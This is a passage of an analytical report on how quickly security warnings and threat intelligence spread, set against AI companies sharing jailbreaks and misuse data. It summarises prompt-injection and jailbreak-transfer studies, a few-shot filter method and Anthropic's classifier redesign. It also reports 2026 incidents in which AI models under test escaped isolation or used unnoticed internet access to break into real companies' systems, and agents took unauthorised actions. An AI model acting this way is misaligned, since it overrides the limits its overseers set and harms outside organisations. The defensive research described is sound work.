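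A warning can also fail after it arrives. *Make notifications great again* describes several campaigns about badly configured nameservers (the machines that translate web addresses into numerical ones). It notes that recipients may distrust, overlook or misunderstand a message. These problems multiply as the number of warnings grows. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2021), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, add that recipients often don't think the problem is important. They found a data protection fault on 12.7% of the 1.3 million websites they scanned and used it to study what makes owners respond.

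The network operators in *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) took a more forceful approach, disconnecting a customer's vulnerable equipment until the customer had repaired it. A customer who loses the connection notices the warning and has a strong reason to act on it. But any improvement then comes from the penalty as well as the information, and the Frontier Model Forum has no power to impose such a penalty on its members.

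Delivery should be much less of a problem for the six AI companies in the Forum's agreement than it was in the website experiments, because they know one another and have set up a channel for this purpose. They also have less reason to suspect that a warning is a fraud. On these two points, the experiments probably understate what a warning between members can do. Outsiders are in a worse position. The researchers who tried at least five routes to report one jailbreak to three developers had much the same difficulty as Stock and colleagues.

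Studies of warnings sent to website owners may overstate how much a warning would speed up repairs at an AI company. Most website owners only had to install a patch or change a setting that someone else had already worked out. An AI developer that hears about a new jailbreak must usually devise its own fix, because a filter or training method that works for a rival's model may not work for its own.

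### Warnings to the makers of software

Software makers are a closer comparison because they also have to write their own fixes. Their products often share flaws because they contain the same code or follow the same faulty standard. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) used these shared flaws to study whether competition affects how quickly makers release patches. It found evidence of separate effects from direct rivals that share a flaw and from companies in other markets that share it.

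The likely explanation is that a patch from one maker puts pressure on the others to fix the flaw. Attackers can study the patch to find the same flaw in other products, and customers can see who is late. This is encouraging for AI developers, which are direct rivals and whose models are vulnerable to many of the same jailbreaks. But an AI company can change a filter without telling anyone, in which case neither customers nor rivals know that it fixed the flaw first. The Forum's exchanges are also confidential, so a warning from a rival provides the information but adds little competitive pressure.

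It is harder to establish whether makers patch a flaw faster when it is made public than when it is reported to them privately. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang studied this with flaws from the US National Vulnerability Database for 2001 to 2003. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed their data. In the raw data, flaws that were public took longer to patch than flaws that only the maker knew about. This doesn't show that publicity slows makers down, because people who find dangerous flaws may be more likely to report them privately, and makers give dangerous flaws priority.

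The reanalysis then adjusted for severity, year, size of the software maker and whether the software was open source, and The Shape of Code concluded that patches for privately reported flaws took about 35% longer on average. This looks like a misreading. The model estimates how fast patches appear, and its average for private reports is positive, which would mean that those patches appeared sooner. The coefficients also imply that the effect reversed over time. For a flaw of average severity, patches for private reports appeared at 2.8 times the rate for public ones in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and only 0.7 times in 2003. The model explains little of the variation, so it doesn't settle the question.

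The data are also more than twenty years old. Many people who find flaws now practise coordinated disclosure with a set publication date, so the maker can't put off a patch indefinitely. The public description of the Forum's agreement doesn't mention such a date.

### Public alerts about flaws under attack

CISA publishes a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Anyone can read it, so every organisation gets the same warning on the same day. Security firms track how long the listed flaws stay unpatched on their customers' machines, and this tracking has produced far more data than any notification experiment. But these data can't show how much the warning itself speeds up patching, because a listing also affects patching in other ways.

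When CISA lists a flaw, US federal civilian agencies are legally required to fix it by a date CISA sets. An agency that patches quickly may be responding to that deadline. Private companies usually have no such duty, so they respond only to the news that the flaw has been listed.

The other difficulty is that CISA lists flaws because attackers are using them, and security teams would hurry to fix many of these even without the list. They may have heard from the product's maker, read about an attack in the news or seen one on their own network. If organisations fix listed flaws faster than unlisted ones, the seriousness of the flaws may explain more of the difference than CISA's warning does.

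A better comparison would measure how quickly federal agencies and similar private organisations fix the same flaw. Both receive the information at the same moment, so a difference in speed would mostly reflect the agencies' deadline. The effect of the information is harder to isolate. Researchers could compare the rate of repair just before and just after a listing, but a listing often coincides with other news about the same attacks.

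#### Repair times in 2025

Organisations fixed listed flaws more slowly in 2025, although the warnings were as public as before. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) gives the main figures. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) adds detail from the security company Qualys, which gave Verizon more than a billion repair records. In the table, an "instance" is one flaw on one system.

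| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed flaws that organisations fixed completely | 38% | 26% | Verizon |
| Median time to complete repair | 32 days | 43 days | Verizon |
| Instances still open 28 days after listing | 27% | 35% | Abbasi |
| Instances fixed before listing | 16.6% | 12.1% | Abbasi |

The second worked case above uses Verizon's 43 days as its repair time. Abbasi also gives a median of 9 days from detecting a flaw to closing it, unchanged from the year before. Verizon's median measures something different, the time to resolve a flaw fully, so an organisation that patches most of its machines in the first week may still need another month for the last few.

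Organisations seem to have slowed down mainly because they had more flaws to patch. According to Verizon, the median organisation had 50% more listed flaws to patch than a year earlier. In the Qualys data, the number of instances rose from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. Organisations fixed 63.7 million of them before listing, 30% more than in 2024, but the share fell because the total grew much faster.

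runZero's *Beyond bugs* quotes a passage in which Verizon's analysts suggest that there may be a "speed of light" for repairs. Even the best organisations fix only 30% to 40% of listed instances in the first week after detecting them. Abbasi takes this as a sign that manual patching has reached its limit and that companies need automated repair. Qualys sells products for managing and repairing vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The figures themselves fit a simpler reading, that most organisations already know about more flaws than they can fix. For them, another warning is useful mainly if it shows which flaw to fix first.

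Most of this evidence concerns installed software, so 43 days is not an estimate of how long it would take to block a jailbreak in a hosted model. But the same volume problem could arise if six companies began sending one another every suspicious prompt.

#### Attacks that begin before the patch

Attackers now exploit flaws much sooner. Google's threat intelligence team measures the time to exploit, counted from a patch's release to the first known attack on the flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means that the attack came before the patch. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* concludes that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

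This average covers only the minority of flaws that attackers did exploit, and a few very early attacks can lower it a lot, so it doesn't mean that attackers usually beat the patch. Adding the 7 days to Verizon's 43 would not give a typical exposure window, because the first figure is a mean across flaws and the second is a median for completing repairs. The absolute number of early attacks is still fairly small. The Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 flaws disclosed in 2025 that attackers had exploited before a patch was available, within its range of 60 to 100 a year over the past five years.

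An outside warning could matter most for those 90 flaws. Before the maker knows about a flaw, defenders have no patch to install and no listing to read. The first victim to notice the attack may be the only defender who knows about the flaw, and the maker can't start fixing it until somebody reports it.

Organisations often learn from outsiders that they have been broken into. *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) covers a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. In 34% of the cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from an outside organisation. Another 14% heard from the attackers themselves, and 52% found the evidence on their own, up from 43% a year earlier. Warnings of an intrusion don't necessarily identify the flaw that let the intruder in, but exploited flaws were the most common way in, accounting for 32% of cases where Mandiant reported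 the entry route.

Across all of Mandiant's cases, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, but in espionage cases the median was 122. Intrusions involving a hidden access tool called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. Discovery is the slow stage in these longer intrusions, as in the first worked example, so a warning from another victim could save months. It would save far less time for an organisation that already has the patch but hasn't installed it.

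## How fast does threat intelligence travel between organisations?

Automatically shared intelligence usually reaches other organisations within hours or days. That is quick enough for a flaw that takes weeks to find, but often too slow for an internet address that an attacker uses for one afternoon. Most existing channels also miss the great majority of attacks, which is a bigger weakness than delay. AI companies almost never publish when they warn one another, so researchers can only estimate a range for the delay from the dates of events before and after each warning.

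### What threat feeds catch, and how late

A threat feed is a regularly updated list of indicators that subscribers load into their security systems. Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, collected 47 feeds of internet addresses and 8 feeds of file fingerprints every hour from December 2017 to July 2018. The feeds came from public sources, commercial providers and Facebook's ThreatExchange, a closed platform on which hundreds of organisations shared data.

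Most indicators appeared in only one feed, including 73% of the addresses listed for scanning the internet for weak points, 88% of those listed for guessing passwords, and over 97% in the other categories, such as spam and malware.

Li and colleagues used a network telescope to measure how much the feeds missed. The telescope is a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so a machine that tries many of them is probably scanning. In three months the telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses, and all the scanning feeds together listed 1.7% of them. Even among scanners that contacted more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day, the feeds listed about 10%.

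When the feeds listed a scanner, they typically did so one to three days after the telescope detected it, though one feed had a median delay of almost nine days. For malicious files, the delay ran from the day of the first upload to VirusTotal, a service that checks files and web addresses with dozens of security tools. Three feeds had a median delay of zero, but in another, a quarter of the files were at least 1,680 days late. These delays don't account for attacks that never reached a feed, so a feed can have short delays and still miss nearly all attacks.

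Nobody has a complete list of malicious addresses to check a feed against, so Li and colleagues looked for obvious mistakes. They found that 33 of the 47 address feeds contained addresses that had not been reachable on the internet in the previous week, although some spam feeds may list these on purpose. They also found that 21 feeds included addresses belonging to popular websites, such as GitHub and Dropbox. A company that automatically blocked every address in these feeds could have cut its staff off from tools they used every day.

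### What low overlap implies

If two feeds have few entries in common, each can tell the other's subscribers a lot that they don't know. But low overlap also suggests that both feeds miss most of the threat. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake: they mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. If feeds *A* and *B* find threats independently, the total number of threats is roughly

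*N* ≈ (entries in *A* × entries in *B*) / entries in both

*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading commercial vendors of threat intelligence, in a market where subscriptions cost about $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Over five months, the vendors had 44 indicators in common, which made up 13% of one list (about 340 entries) and 1.3% of the other (about 3,400). Multiplying the list sizes and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated total of about 26,000 threats, of which the two vendors together found 14%.

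The estimate of 26,000 is rough because it assumes the vendors' searches are independent, and they probably aren't. If each vendor mostly sees attacks on its own customers, the two will seldom find the same attacks, and the true total is lower than 26,000. If both mainly find the most conspicuous attacks, the true total is higher. The telescope count doesn't depend on this assumption, and it also showed very low coverage.

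The vendors didn't agree much more when they were following the same attackers. Both claimed to track 22 of the same groups, but on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators for those groups appeared in both feeds, depending on the type of indicator. When both vendors listed an indicator, the second listed it more than a month after the first on average, although 44 cases are too few to give a reliable figure. Companies that share directly may do better. A team leader at an oil and gas company told the researchers that its network of companies in the same sector quite often had information before its paid vendors did.

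Like these vendors, OpenAI and Anthropic may hold very different lists of accounts and addresses, even though both accuse DeepSeek and Moonshot of distillation. If so, exchanging the lists would give each company a lot of new information, but it would help them block distillers only if the distillers used the same accounts, addresses or payment methods against both.

### How often attackers reuse their infrastructure

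Google could study this kind of reuse because attackers target many of its services. In *The Abuse Sharing Economy*, Thomas, Amira and colleagues (2016) pooled two weeks of abuse reports from six of them, including Gmail and YouTube, covering 45 million internet addresses. Only 6% of the addresses attacked two or more services within 24 hours, but they accounted for 5% to 43% of the abuse on each service. With reports from the other services, the average service could have blocked 14% of the abuse it received.

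That figure depends on the services warning one another the same day. Two thirds of the addresses were abusive on only one day, so a list that arrived a day late would have been useless against most of them. It would still have helped somewhat, because the worst 1% of addresses tended to stay abusive for longer and produced 48% to 82% of the abuse on each service.

Blocking every reported address would also have shut out honest users, because many people can share one internet address and 62% of the abusive addresses carried legitimate traffic too. Depending on whose reports it used, Google could have turned away up to 16% of the honest users opening accounts. Thomas and colleagues therefore recommend treating a shared report as one signal among several.

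Rival chatbots resemble each other more than Gmail resembles YouTube, so an attacker may have more reason to try several. But a reseller with 20,000 fraudulent accounts can easily use different accounts for each developer, so a shared description of how the accounts behave might stay useful longer than a list of their names.

### The cost of checking first

Organisations that receive threat intelligence want someone to check it, and checking takes time. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group founded in March 2020 that grew to more than 4,000 members. Its main product was a free list of malicious web domains. Only 47 members submitted indicators through its main channel, and ten of them supplied 90% of the submissions.

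To avoid false alarms, the coalition normally required at least 10 of VirusTotal's scanners to have flagged a domain before listing it automatically. Only 21 scanners detected more than 5% of the domains on the list, so about half of the useful scanners had to flag a domain first. Only 5.14% of the domains that members submitted through the channel were listed. The rule was most likely to exclude new domains that hardly anyone else had noticed, which were the most valuable submissions.

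The list was still useful. Existing defences had acted first on 58.4% of the listed domains, but on only 25.1% of those with pandemic-related names. For the other three quarters of the pandemic domains, the coalition gave defenders an earlier warning or the only one. These percentages leave out any domains that existing defences caught and the coalition missed. But pandemic domains made up only 2.6% of the list, because most of it came from security companies and covered ordinary phishing.

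Quad9, a service that blocks harmful domains for its users, at one point blocked only 30% of the domains on the list. After it began importing the list in May 2020, it blocked almost all of them. Quad9 could act that quickly because blocking a domain doesn't require repairing anything.

An AI clearinghouse would have to make the same choice between speed and certainty. If it waited for several developers to reproduce a jailbreak before passing it on, its warnings would be reliable, but some would arrive after the attackers had moved on.

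### Newer measurements

How fast threat intelligence travels depends partly on its type. *Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 6 million items that ten public sources shared between 2014 and 2023. About 72% of the web addresses appeared in these sources on or before the day they appeared on VirusTotal, but malware signatures were much slower to appear. The items also offered little practical help, since only 0.09% of the indicators came with a rule for detecting the attack.

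Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, traced how information spreads between security vendors. They put traceable indicators into test programs, submitted the programs to vendors and watched where the indicators turned up. Once vendors passed an indicator on, somebody almost always acted against it. But some vendors shared only part of what they had extracted, and certain "bottleneck" vendors held information back for hours or days. Computers can send an indicator in seconds, so most of that delay probably comes from how the vendors work.

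Well-known attacks get a much faster response. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) studied YARA rules, the patterns defenders share for recognising malicious files. The first rule for the WannaCry ransomware appeared the same day, and the first for Sunburst, a backdoor hidden in SolarWinds software, appeared within two days. Attackers had been using Sunburst for months before anyone discovered it, so the two days are evidently counted from when the attack became known and leave out the months when a private warning would have been most useful.

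Overlap between sources is still low. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that collects indicators from social media in several languages. In a 31-day comparison, each of six public feeds lacked between 83.0% and 99.6% of the system's indicators. Of the 1,126 indicators that also appeared in the feeds, the system reported 18.7% first. Some of the missing indicators may be wrong, and a system that accepts more rumours will also report more indicators that no other source lists.

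### Automated Indicator Sharing

The US government has tried automatic exchange on a national scale. CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing programme began in 2016 under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (below, the 2015 Act). Companies and agencies send indicators to CISA in a standard format, and its system distributes them to the other participants. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general has audited the programme several times.

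The 2020 audit found that participation and volume had grown since the start, but the quality of the information had barely improved. Few participants were contributing indicators, and CISA was short of staff. Two years later, the auditors reported that most indicators lacked the context recipients needed to act on them. A security team that receives only an internet address doesn't learn what the attacker did with it, when, or how confident the sender is. The auditors blamed the system's limited functions and, again, a lack of staff.

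According to the 2024 audit, the number of indicators shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. One important federal agency had stopped contributing because of security concerns, and CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. The next audit found that volume had recovered by 2024, but mostly because of a few contributors.

The programme shared indicators quickly, but speed didn't give participants enough reason to contribute or to rely on what they received. Like the COVID-19 coalition, it also depended on very few sources. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement has only six members, so it could lose a large share of its intelligence if one company stopped sharing.

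### How long AI companies take to tell others

Four cases with at least some public dates give an idea of the intervals at AI companies. The first three come from reports published in November 2025, and the fourth is the July 2026 distillation campaign against OpenAI.

Google's threat intelligence team described PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware that used Gemini to rewrite its own code so that security software wouldn't recognise it. Microsoft described SesameOp, a backdoor that received commands through an OpenAI API. Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about thirty organisations, a few of which succeeded.

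| Case | Detected | Accounts closed | Others told privately | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX (Google) | Early June 2025 | Date not public | Date not public, if at all | 5 November 2025 |
| SesameOp (Microsoft) | July 2025 | By OpenAI; date not public | Microsoft told OpenAI; date not public | 3 November 2025 |
| Espionage with Claude (Anthropic) | Mid-September 2025 | During the next ten days | Victims and authorities during the same ten days; no public date for rivals | 13 November 2025 |
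| Distillation of hidden reasoning (OpenAI) | 1 July 2026 | Campaign stopped by 28 July | Frontier Model Forum told; date not public | 30 September 2026 |

In these four cases, companies published two to five months after detection, so a rival relying on public reports would have waited that long. The cases aren't a representative sample, because companies choose which campaigns to describe and which dates to give. OpenAI often mentions in its regular threat reports that it shared information with other companies, but it generally doesn't say when.

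SesameOp is the clearest example of one company giving another information it couldn't get itself. Microsoft's investigators found the tool on a victim's network, while OpenAI saw only the use of its own service. OpenAI disabled the account after Microsoft shared its findings, but the public record doesn't show how many days that took.

Anthropic also needed those ten days to work out how large the operation was. It closed accounts as it found them, and it could have warned other developers during the investigation too. The attackers' AI agents sometimes made several requests a second, so they could have done a great deal elsewhere in even one day.

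### Legal deadlines for telling the government

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large frontier AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act will require a report within 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

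Anthropic's ten-day investigation would have finished within California's 15-day deadline but not New York's 72-hour one, if both had run from the first detection. In the July campaign, OpenAI stopped the operation 27 days after the first low-level activity, so both deadlines would have passed. But the deadlines apply only to incidents that meet the legal definition, and the company must first realise it has one. California's definition mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk. Using fake accounts to copy a model's reasoning probably wouldn't qualify, and neither would most of the misuse companies describe in their threat reports.

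Even when a report qualifies, the law doesn't require California to warn other developers about it, though the state may pass it to other parts of government. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the yearly public summary will be anonymised and combine many incidents. An official who wanted to warn other developers would have to work out which of their models had the same flaw, and might need the reporting company's permission to reveal the technical details.

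### Automation and AI triage

AI could shorten several steps between discovering a threat and warning others. A model can read a long incident report, pull out the indicators, match them to earlier reports and write a summary for each recipient. A recipient could then use AI to test a reported jailbreak on its own model within minutes. AI would help least where people cause the delay, for example when lawyers review a message before it goes out or a manager waits until the company has fixed its own product.

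Triage, or deciding which reports deserve attention first, is difficult when real threats are rare. Suppose a sharing centre receives 10,000 reports a day and 100 are real. An AI filter that passes 95% of the real reports and 5% of the others would send analysts 95 real threats and 495 false ones, so only 16% of what they read would be real. If the filter passed only 0.5% of the false reports, that share would rise to about 66%. Reducing false alarms would therefore help the centre far more than catching the last five real threats.

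False alarms already take up a lot of defenders' time. For their 2020 study, Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid intelligence. The interviewees worried less about missing threats than about wasting their analysts' time, and preferred small, carefully selected feeds. A manager at a security provider described phoning customers at two in the morning about critical alerts that very often turned out to be false. Geras and Schreck interviewed 25 experts for *The “Big Beast to Tackle”* (2024) and report that many organisations want high-quality intelligence but may struggle to check it systematically.

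Automated exchange can make these problems worse by spreading mistakes as quickly as good information. According to *Mining the YARA Ecosystem*, the shared rules that take the most computing power are often the least precise, so adopting them can slow an organisation's systems and cause more false alarms. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024) also cites a survey in which 46% of respondents were dissatisfied that expired indicators stayed in their feeds. Recipients who lose trust in a channel may ignore its urgent warnings.

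Attackers can also exploit automatic analysis. Security vendors run suspicious files in isolated test systems, and Galloway and colleagues found that these systems are often easy to recognise. A malicious program that detects one can behave harmlessly until the test is over. Attackers might be able to trick an AI system that reads incident reports in a similar way, for example by writing a fake report to get a legitimate customer blocked.

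AI companies could warn each other about a jailbreak immediately, before anyone else has reproduced it. They could label the warning as unconfirmed, in the same way that commercial vendors already attach a confidence level to their indicators, and let each recipient decide whether to test it. Blocking accounts automatically would require stronger evidence, because a mistake would shut out a real customer.

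## Do AI companies repair their models sooner when they share attacks?

A single example of a jailbreak can be enough to build a useful defence, so a warning from a rival could plausibly save an AI company a lot of time. But no company appears to have published repair times that would show whether it does. The best-documented timeline follows a public disclosure rather than a private warning. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. Anthropic searched its records in response, and three days after the disclosure it had found three incidents of its own.

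A shared jailbreak can usually speed up a repair only if the same kind of attack works on the recipient's model. The recipient must also be able to turn the example into a defence that stops more than that one prompt.

### How far attacks carry over between models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people tried to plant hidden instructions in the emails, web pages and code that AI agents read while working for someone else. The participants produced 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models, and the researchers reran a selection of 2,679 on every model.

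The selected attacks worked 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and 53% of the time on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. Warnings from the developer of the most resistant model are therefore likely to matter to every other developer, but that developer can expect to learn less from the warnings it receives. These success rates may be somewhat too high, because contestants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next.

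*APort Vault* (2026) found much less carry-over when it tested whether AI agents would make payments they had no permission to make. The researchers replayed 2,809 attacks against 14 models. Of the 83 attacks that beat any model, 43 beat only one, and none beat more than five. By these counts, an attack that had beaten one model would on average have beaten about one of the other thirteen. The counts exclude the test's top level, where the agent's own instructions told it to comply. They also cover only completed payments, and the models' behaviour in requesting payments carried over far more readily. How useful a warning is to a rival therefore depends partly on what counts as a successful attack.

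Similar models tend to be vulnerable to the same attacks. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tried 10,329 prompts on 20 models that anyone can download. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer from one model to another if it worked strongly on the first and if the two models represented harmless prompts in similar ways. When they trained a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to harmless questions, jailbreaks developed on the student became more effective against the teacher. Companies that distil a rival's model could therefore end up with a copy that is useful for developing attacks on the original, which gives developers another reason to warn one another about distillation.

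Even models trained in the same way have partly different weaknesses. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 small models that had all received the same safety training. When two models came from separate training runs on the same data, the most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both in only 27% of pairs. Still, the prompts that worked most often on one model worked only about 8% less often on a model trained on different data. A company that receives a rival's collection of jailbreaks should therefore test all of it, and repeat the test on each new model it trains, because the attacks that work best on the rival's models may not be the ones that work best on its own. The models in the study had a billion parameters, far fewer than any frontier model, so the exact figures may not hold for the companies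 in the Forum.

### From a few examples to a filter

Retraining a model is slow, so companies also use filters, which are separate programs that read a prompt or an answer and block it if it looks dangerous. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a filter could learn from very few examples. Their best method works like this:

1. Collect at least one prompt that got past the safeguards.
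2. Have a language model write many variants that apply the same trick to other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues generated 1,000 for each type of jailbreak.
3. Train the filter on these variants together with harmless prompts.
4. Run the filter on ordinary conversations, and set its threshold so that it blocks no more of them than before.
5. Deploy the filter, and watch for attacks that still get through.

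Peng and colleagues tried this with six types of jailbreak on three models, including GPT-4o. After seeing one example of each type, the filter reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions it had not seen by a factor of more than 15. When the filter learned without the variants, about 12% of attacks still succeeded on average, compared with about 1.3% when it learned from all of them.

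A rival's warning directly shortens only the first step, but the other four can't begin until that step is done. Filters also make it less important whether an attack on one company's model works on another's. A company can train its filter on a jailbreak reported by a rival even if its own current model already resists it, provided the filter doesn't start blocking harmless requests.

The "rapid" in the paper's title refers to how few examples the filter needs. Peng and colleagues didn't measure how long a company takes to protect its customers after receiving a warning. They also assumed that someone could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. They wrote the altered versions of the jailbreaks themselves, so nobody was trying to get around the new filter. They warn that attackers who know how the defence works may find ways to exploit it, and that it offers little protection where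 a single dangerous answer could do great harm.

Information about a jailbreak may stay useful to defenders for longer than the internet addresses in threat feeds. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tested a detector that researchers retrained every week on its own labels for that week's prompts. The retraining kept the detector effective, which the researchers attributed to how slowly widely usable jailbreaks changed. If so, a warning that arrives a week late could still be useful.

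Some attacks require a new design, not just more examples of the attack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described a system with one filter for prompts and another for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's further testing had found attacks that got past both filters, partly because the second judged answers without seeing the prompts. The researchers replaced the pair with a filter that reads each answer together with its prompt. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. That is about half the rate, although 2 is a very small number to rely on.

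The new filter cost about 50% more to run, so the team redesigned it again, with a cheap first check that passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. In a trial on real traffic, the final version flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the first generation. A rival that still filters prompts and answers separately would probably gain more from this published design than from a list of the attacks that led to it. Anthropic doesn't say when it found the weaknesses or deployed the fix, so the year between the two papers doesn't show how long the repair took.

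### When companies test each other's models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models and published the results. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic examined whether OpenAI's models flattered users, tried to preserve themselves or helped people misuse them. The exercise revealed some flaws in each company's models and ways to improve future tests. VentureBeat reported that reasoning models generally resisted jailbreaks well.

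Neither company appears to have published when it repaired the flaws the other found, so the exercise is evidence that a rival's testers can find flaws, but not that the repairs came any sooner. VentureBeat also quoted Anthropic's argument that no single team can explore every useful way to design such tests. If so, sharing tests may help more than sharing individual failures, because a company can rerun a test on every model it builds.

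Dziemian and colleagues' competition was a later, broader joint test. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI security institutes co-wrote the paper. The organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on models that anyone can download, and gave the full collection only to the two institutes. The organisers therefore didn't give OpenAI the attacks that had beaten Claude, even though the results suggest that these were among the most likely to work on OpenAI's models.

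In the paper, the selected attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This could reflect repairs, but some of the difference was to be expected because contestants had attacked the older model directly and never had the chance to attack the newer one. There is also no sign that shared attacks caused the improvement.

### One report for several developers

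A company can also learn of a flaw from the person who found it, even if its rivals say nothing. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common system for such reports, building on a 2025 paper led by Longpre. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Researchers who had found a flaw affecting several developers had repeatedly asked the team where to report it, and the team often had to tell them to fill in several different forms.

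Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers passed reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Their survey covered public reporting systems, so it may have missed private exchanges through the Frontier Model Forum.

A reporter using their system, FLARE-AI, first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The system doesn't accept reports of such material, but it tells the reporter whom to contact instead. For other flaws, the reporter fills in at least six fields. The software then produces a report in a standard machine-readable format and suggests recipients based on the models involved. The reporter can send the report to all the chosen developers, security agencies and databases at once.

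This would mainly cut the sharing delay, but it might also speed up checking. Developers told the team that they need to know the model's exact version and whether the reporter reached it through a website, an app or another company's product. Most existing forms don't ask for all these details in a standard way.

FLARE-AI would have helped the researchers who used at least five routes to report one jailbreak. It would not help with attacks that a company sees only in its own logs. Sending reports of an unpatched flaw to many recipients also makes a leak more likely, though the system doesn't store reports centrally by default. Longpre and colleagues have tested early versions with security researchers, but they leave measuring whether the system increases reporting or speeds up the response to future work.

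### The test incidents of 2026

In summer 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had entered real computer systems during testing. The dates show how quickly one company can react to another's announcement.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-July | Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, announces that an AI agent broke into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its own models were responsible |
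| 23 July | Anthropic begins searching its test records and halts its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies its testing partner and the three affected organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings and urges other developers to do similar searches |
| By 6 August | Meta confirms an incident |
| September | Anthropic discloses a fourth incident; Google confirms that Gemini entered three companies' systems |

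Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in response to OpenAI's disclosure. The earliest incidents it found dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months, including by the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach at first. Anthropic might have found them eventually, but OpenAI's disclosure almost certainly led it to find them sooner.

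The two companies had different faults. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software meant to isolate them, and that it had told the software's maker privately. Anthropic's models had an internet connection that nobody knew about. Through a channel that shared only confirmed vulnerabilities, Anthropic would have learned about the flaw in the isolation software, which played no part in Anthropic's incidents. The useful information was that a model under test could attack real systems without its developer noticing.

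It is less clear what led the other companies to find their incidents. Mann broke the news of Meta's case in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, using unnamed sources. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that Meta had confirmed that it was investigating the incident and that a misconfiguration had given the model internet access. The Indian Express reported Google's cases in September. Either company may have searched its records because of the earlier disclosures, but neither seems to have confirmed this publicly.

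The British government's AI Security Institute reported a separate group of cases on 4 August. ComplexDiscovery describes 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models. The institute had deliberately given these agents internet access, so only their behaviour was a problem.

#### What a fast response missed

Anthropic's first search was quick but missed the records containing a fourth incident, from January. In September, Anthropic disclosed that incident, which it had found while preparing records for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

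The company also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, disregarding evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A rival that relied only on the July report might have secured its test network without correcting its models' behaviour.

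Anthropic halted its tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but changing how its models behave has taken longer. It built new tests that recreate parts of incidents at Anthropic and other companies, including OpenAI. In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models behaved similarly about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks changes to its training may explain the improvement, so it can't simply be credited to OpenAI's disclosure.

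#### Would a private warning have been faster?

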